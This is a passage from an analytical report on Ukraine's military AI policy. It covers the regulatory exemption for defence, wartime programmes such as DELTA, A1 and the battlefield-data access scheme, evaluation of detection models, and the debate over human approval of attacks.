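The ministry's 2023 announcement of the Roadmap neither set rules for military AI nor exempted it. But in the White Paper, under the heading "Defence Sector is Not Subject to Regulation", the ministry wrote that it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI systems in defence. It argued that if Ukraine restricted itself, Russia would gain an advantage by not adopting the same limits. The ministry wanted international humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, to govern responsible military use. It proposed a new convention, or changes to existing ones, with an effective way to check that states comply.

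The EU AI Act also leaves out military AI. Article 2 excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. Ukraine's main reason for leaving out military AI is the war, while the EU's reasons are mostly legal. National security is the responsibility of each member state, and the EU considers international law a better framework for the use of lethal force.

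Kozhukhar and Petrenko describe the Ukrainian exemption as consistent with the EU's. The two have similar results, but the word "exclusively" makes the EU's boundary clearer. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to the police, the Act applies to the police version. The White Paper refers only to "the defence sector" and doesn't explain how to treat products with both military and civilian customers. This gap matters because the Ukrainian government wants companies to adapt wartime technology for civilian markets.

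The planned law has no published text, so its scope is not settled. A law modelled on the EU AI Act would most likely exclude purely military systems. But the draft 2030 Strategy calls for a national system for classifying AI by risk, with separate provisions for defence and security. This would go further than the White Paper, which proposed nothing for defence at national level, although classifying a system does not restrict it. The Ministry of Defence has also taken part in workshops on adopting the EU AI Act.

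International rules on AI do not fill the gap. The Council of Europe's convention, which Ukraine has signed, excludes national defence.

In 2024 Goncharuk pointed out that defence AI had no equivalent of the civilian AI roadmap. His working group's 2023 recommendations were only advisory, and the military did not have its own AI concept until 2026.

### The argument over wartime rules

In his Futurium article, Goncharuk cited the experience of the war to argue for lighter rules. He wrote that volunteers and private companies had done most of the work on military AI since 2022, and that they built many systems without regard to privacy requirements because the goal was survival. If they had followed the law strictly, he argued, Ukraine might not have done so well on the battlefield. He concluded that small countries should not copy the laws of large ones and should prepare special regimes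 for war.

Goncharuk also said the 2020 Concept's defence passage was short because its drafters had removed material on defence and cybersecurity to avoid public complaints, a decision he came to regard as a mistake. He would have preferred one document with a peacetime version and a wartime version. He accused some critics who had raised concerns about ethics and human rights of being Russian agents, but he named nobody, and the accusation does not address those concerns.

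He proposed a special regime with different rules for wartime. It would settle, for instance, what happens after the war to personal data that developers collected during it.

The ministry itself made the main points of the human rights objection, although it was writing about civilian AI. In the White Paper, it warned that a policy focused only on innovation could create "an uncontrolled environment" in which people's rights are unprotected. It also wrote that it is important to know who is responsible when an AI system causes damage.

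These points also apply to some military systems. If face-recognition software at a checkpoint wrongly matches a civilian to a wanted person, someone has to correct the match quickly, and someone has to answer for the mistake. The ministry argued that in civilian life a ban and the right to go to court are not enough without a regulator. For defence, it relies on an international agreement that does not yet exist, and it offered no interim arrangement. The laws of war and Ukraine's other legislation still apply, as do the Concept's ethical principles, at least formally, but none of these provides a body to supervise military AI.

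The argument about Russia's advantage is convincing against rules that would delay a weapon or limit what it can do. It is much weaker against a duty to record who approved a system, or to delete personal data the forces no longer need, because these rules would take some staff time but give Russia little advantage.

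## Wartime military AI and drone programmes compared with the Concept

Private companies and volunteers started most of Ukraine's military AI projects in 2022, after the full-scale invasion began. They collected data, trained software to recognise weapons and searched social media for disinformation. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that the Ukrainian non-profit OCHI gathered 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews.

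State support became more systematic in 2023. Brave1 awarded 84 grants worth $1.53 million that year for AI and other defence technology, and the government planned more than $39 million for Brave1 in 2024. The Ministry of Digital Transformation also ran the Army of Drones with the General Staff. That programme began in 2022 as a fundraising campaign and later bought drones and trained pilots, so much of its work had little to do with AI.

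On 14 January 2026 Fedorov moved from the digital ministry to the Ministry of Defence, as Rzheutska (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new defense minister Fedorov eyes army tech reform*. In March the Armed Forces approved their own concept for using AI and formed units to test AI products in combat, according to dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI*. The same month, Cabinet Resolution No. 310 gave developers controlled access to battlefield data, and the Ministry of Defence opened an AI centre, A1, with British support. The centre's priorities include analysing battlefield data, building drones that work under jamming and cutting military paperwork, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's defense minister outlines key priorities for A1 Defense AI Center*.

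President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov in July, after Fedorov had spent six months as defence minister (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). The data programme continued under his successor, Yevhenii Khmara. Britain signed an agreement for access in August (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*), and Denmark followed in November (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*).

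### The Concept's seven defence tasks in practice

DELTA, the armed forces' battle management system, is the closest match for the Concept's command and control priority. It combines reports from soldiers, sensors and drones into one picture of the battlefield, which commanders use to plan operations. In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, authorised its use at all levels of the armed forces, according to dev.ua. A1 is developing SPECTR, a system that would automate headquarters tasks and predict Russian manoeuvres. SPECTR was still being tested in September 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*.

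Wartime programmes offer many examples of the next task, AI in weapons and equipment. Some drones can keep following a target when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Ukraine also uses AI in interceptor drones, ground robots and gun turrets, while coordinated swarms remain at the pilot stage. But people still flew most drones in June 2026, as Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*.

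The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes technology that can automate 95% of the work of intercepting a Shahed, a type of attack drone. This figure is not the share of Shaheds shot down. Zelenskyy has said that ground robots supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, but the total includes supply runs and evacuations, and he did not specify how many of the robots used AI.

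The Concept also called for AI to collect and analyse information during combat. By August 2026, an automatic detection system in DELTA was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. This is the clearest case of a fielded system doing what the Concept describes.

Public evidence shows that AI systems for intelligence analysis exist, but not how well they work. The US company Primer adapted its software to transcribe intercepted Russian radio messages, and Palantir, also a US company, helped combine satellite images with other data. Griselda, a project supported by Brave1, uses AI to gather intelligence. None of the three has published accuracy figures, which is unsurprising for secret work.

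The figures for cyber defence are more precise. Khmelnykov, Taran and Karpenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, studied Ukraine's use of AI between 2020 and 2025 by comparing results before and after its introduction. They used official reports and twelve interviews with people from state agencies, AI companies and defence analysis. At CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency response team, the response time to an attack fell from 60 minutes to 12. The team stopped 73% of threats before they escalated. Its tools included behavioural analysis, which the Concept had specifically called for.

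A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the software, because NATO's cyber defence centre and private companies were helping Ukraine during the same period and CERT-UA's staff were gaining experience. Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. The paper gives a total of more than 25,000 detected attacks, but also a rate of over 2,200 a month in 2022–2023, which would mean about 53,000 in those two years alone. It puts the extra warning of disruption to infrastructure at 4–6 hours in one place and 5–7 in another. The paper states that access to confidential data was limited. Because CERT-UA also deals with attacks on civilian bodies, its results do not show how well military networks fared.

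Work on simulation and "cognitive modelling" is at an earlier stage. A1 is building simulated environments for testing new products, and the Ministry of Defence lists forecasting enemy actions among DELTA's uses. There is no public evidence of cognitive modelling in the sense of mapping causes and effects.

There is also no public evidence of a fielded AI system for the last task, analysing what military units are capable of. The nearest thing is a new method for supplying drones to brigades, in which the Ministry of Defence automatically calculates needs from the units' data. A brigade's drone needs are only a small part of what determines whether it can, for example, hold a town.

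### From battlefield video to a tested model

A company developing software to recognise armoured vehicles in drone video needs a large number of labelled images, which few private firms could collect. The Ministry of Defence has 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, on a platform called Avengers Labs. They include images of tanks, artillery, infantry and aerial targets, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

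Even a collection of this size has gaps, because it contains only what Ukrainian crews have filmed. The software may do badly in fog if few frames show vehicles in fog, and it will learn to identify tractors as armoured vehicles if someone has labelled them that way.

The company must then apply for access, which is free for Ukrainian companies. Under Resolution No. 310, it sends the ministry a proposal with evidence that it meets the criteria and has no links to Russia, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters. The ministry has 30 days to review the proposal. If it approves, the two sides sign an agreement that covers confidentiality, monitoring and liability.

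The company trains its model inside the platform and may not copy or remove the images. Up to 12 British defence companies can work under the same restriction, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. The rule keeps sensitive footage out of circulation, but it could make labelling errors harder for developers to find.

Avengers Labs also lets companies evaluate their models. A good evaluation has to count false alarms as well as missed targets. The ministry has reported that its own detection system, trained on the same data, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, but it gave neither a false-alarm rate nor a description of the test. A system that finds 70 of the 100 real targets in a video has a detection rate of 70%, however many harmless objects it also marks. If it marks 30, most of its alerts are right, but if it marks 630, nine alerts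 in ten are wrong and operators will soon start to ignore them.

A model can also score well on stored video and then fail at the front, for instance because Russian troops have changed their camouflage. A second measure, Resolution No. 489 of April 2026, therefore lets the Ministry of Defence buy a limited quantity of a new product for selected units to use in combat. The trial ends with a report on whether the product does what its maker promised, whether it solves the problem and whether the forces should adopt it. Video and log files can support the findings.

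This is an improvement, because new products previously reached units without any regular system, but it still depends on the quality of the reports. A product that works in one sector may fail in another where jamming is heavier, and a brigade under attack may have little time to keep records. Danylo Tsvok, the head of A1, said in June 2026 that his team was still working out with units how to measure AI's contribution across the whole process (LB.ua, *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy*, 2026).

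### Whether a person should approve each attack

Many specialists want a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a weapon's decision to attack. Goncharuk has argued that this principle is very hard to sustain in the current war.

His first reason is that only two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and engaging it, so an operator's approval could become a formality. Approval also needs a working connection, which jamming often cuts. Finally, the same drone can fly with or without a pilot, so it is almost impossible to establish afterwards which mode it used. Ukraine might therefore follow a rule that nobody could enforce against Russia. Goncharuk concluded that full autonomy would give a defender significant advantages and could be more precise than traditional artillery.

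In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar called human confirmation a matter of safety more than ethics. She described cases in which recognition software mistakenly classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error decided they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

Her example weakens the argument about enforcement, because an army has good reason to keep a check that protects its own soldiers, whatever the enemy does. The jamming argument is also limited to drones that have to find their own targets after losing contact. In other cases, an operator can choose a target while the connection works and let the software follow it afterwards. Goncharuk's point about speed is strongest for defence against incoming missiles and drones, which have no people on board. Mistakes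 there are usually less serious than mistakes about a person on the ground, although an interceptor could still hit a friendly aircraft.

Ukraine officially agrees with Bondar. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense AI Center A1* reports Tsvok's position that the country is not pursuing fully autonomous combat systems and that people must keep control of final decisions. But he told LB.ua that he could accept a gun turret operating alone if its users knew where the enemy was coming from and were certain that no friendly forces were in the area. He added that the possible presence of civilians would create risks that someone has to manage.

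Tsvok has also said that AI systems could eventually become so much faster than people that human involvement would slow decisions down, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026). The Ministry of Defence already describes a use in which an unmanned system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". It does not specify whether a person confirms the attack. If nobody does, this common use is hard to reconcile with the official position.

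### Did the Concept lead to these programmes?

The best evidence for the Concept's influence is the number of people who moved from the digital ministry to defence. Fedorov is the obvious example. Oleksii Vyskub, first deputy digital minister from 2019, worked on the digital ministry's military projects during the war and then became first deputy defence minister, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government approves updated roster of Deputy Ministers at the Ministry of Defence*. Newsday (2026) reported that Tsvok held the government's top civilian AI post before moving to A1. A1's technical head, Dmytro Ovcharenko, also came from the digital ministry, according to Ukrainian News' *Ministry of Defense of Ukraine announces launch of Defense AI Center*.

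The expert committee is another link, because it organised training for military personnel on uses of AI before the full-scale war. The digital ministry also worked with the Ministry of Defence, the armed forces, a military intelligence institute and Palantir to create Brave1 Dataroom, a store of data for training military AI. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to it.

This shows that the ministry behind the Concept mattered, but not that the Concept itself did. Fedorov's officials could have started Brave1 without the 2020 order, and the committee existed before the Cabinet approved the Concept.

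The Concept's tasks match the wartime systems, but this is weaker evidence because the tasks are broad enough to fit almost any modern army's AI work. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters in April 2026 that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan missile and drone attacks. Such planning would also fit the Concept's command and control task.

Brave1's grants in 2023 alone came to about three times the total budget requested for the Concept for 2021–2023. DELTA, the most important system in the comparison, came from a Ministry of Defence centre rather than the digital ministry.

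The timing of the wartime programmes doesn't fit the Concept well either. The Concept's 2021 action plan included defining priority tasks for AI in defence, but the Armed Forces did not approve their own AI concept until 2026, after four years of full-scale war. Volunteers and companies had already begun their own work by then.

Officials have also given other reasons for the programmes. When the Cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, Yulia Svyrydenko, then prime minister, cited companies' demand for Ukraine's unique data and the forces' need to find and strike the enemy more effectively, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). She did not mention the Concept, but politicians rarely list earlier policy documents in such announcements, so the omission proves little. The WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, the digital ministry's own AI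 centre, is a more telling case. Its goals include bringing AI into defence, but its website cites the WINWIN innovation strategy, not the Concept, as the basis for its creation.

The Concept may still have helped by making military AI a recognised part of the digital ministry's work before the invasion. But the war explains the programmes' urgency, data and most of their funding much better, and there is no public evidence that any major programme began because of the Concept.
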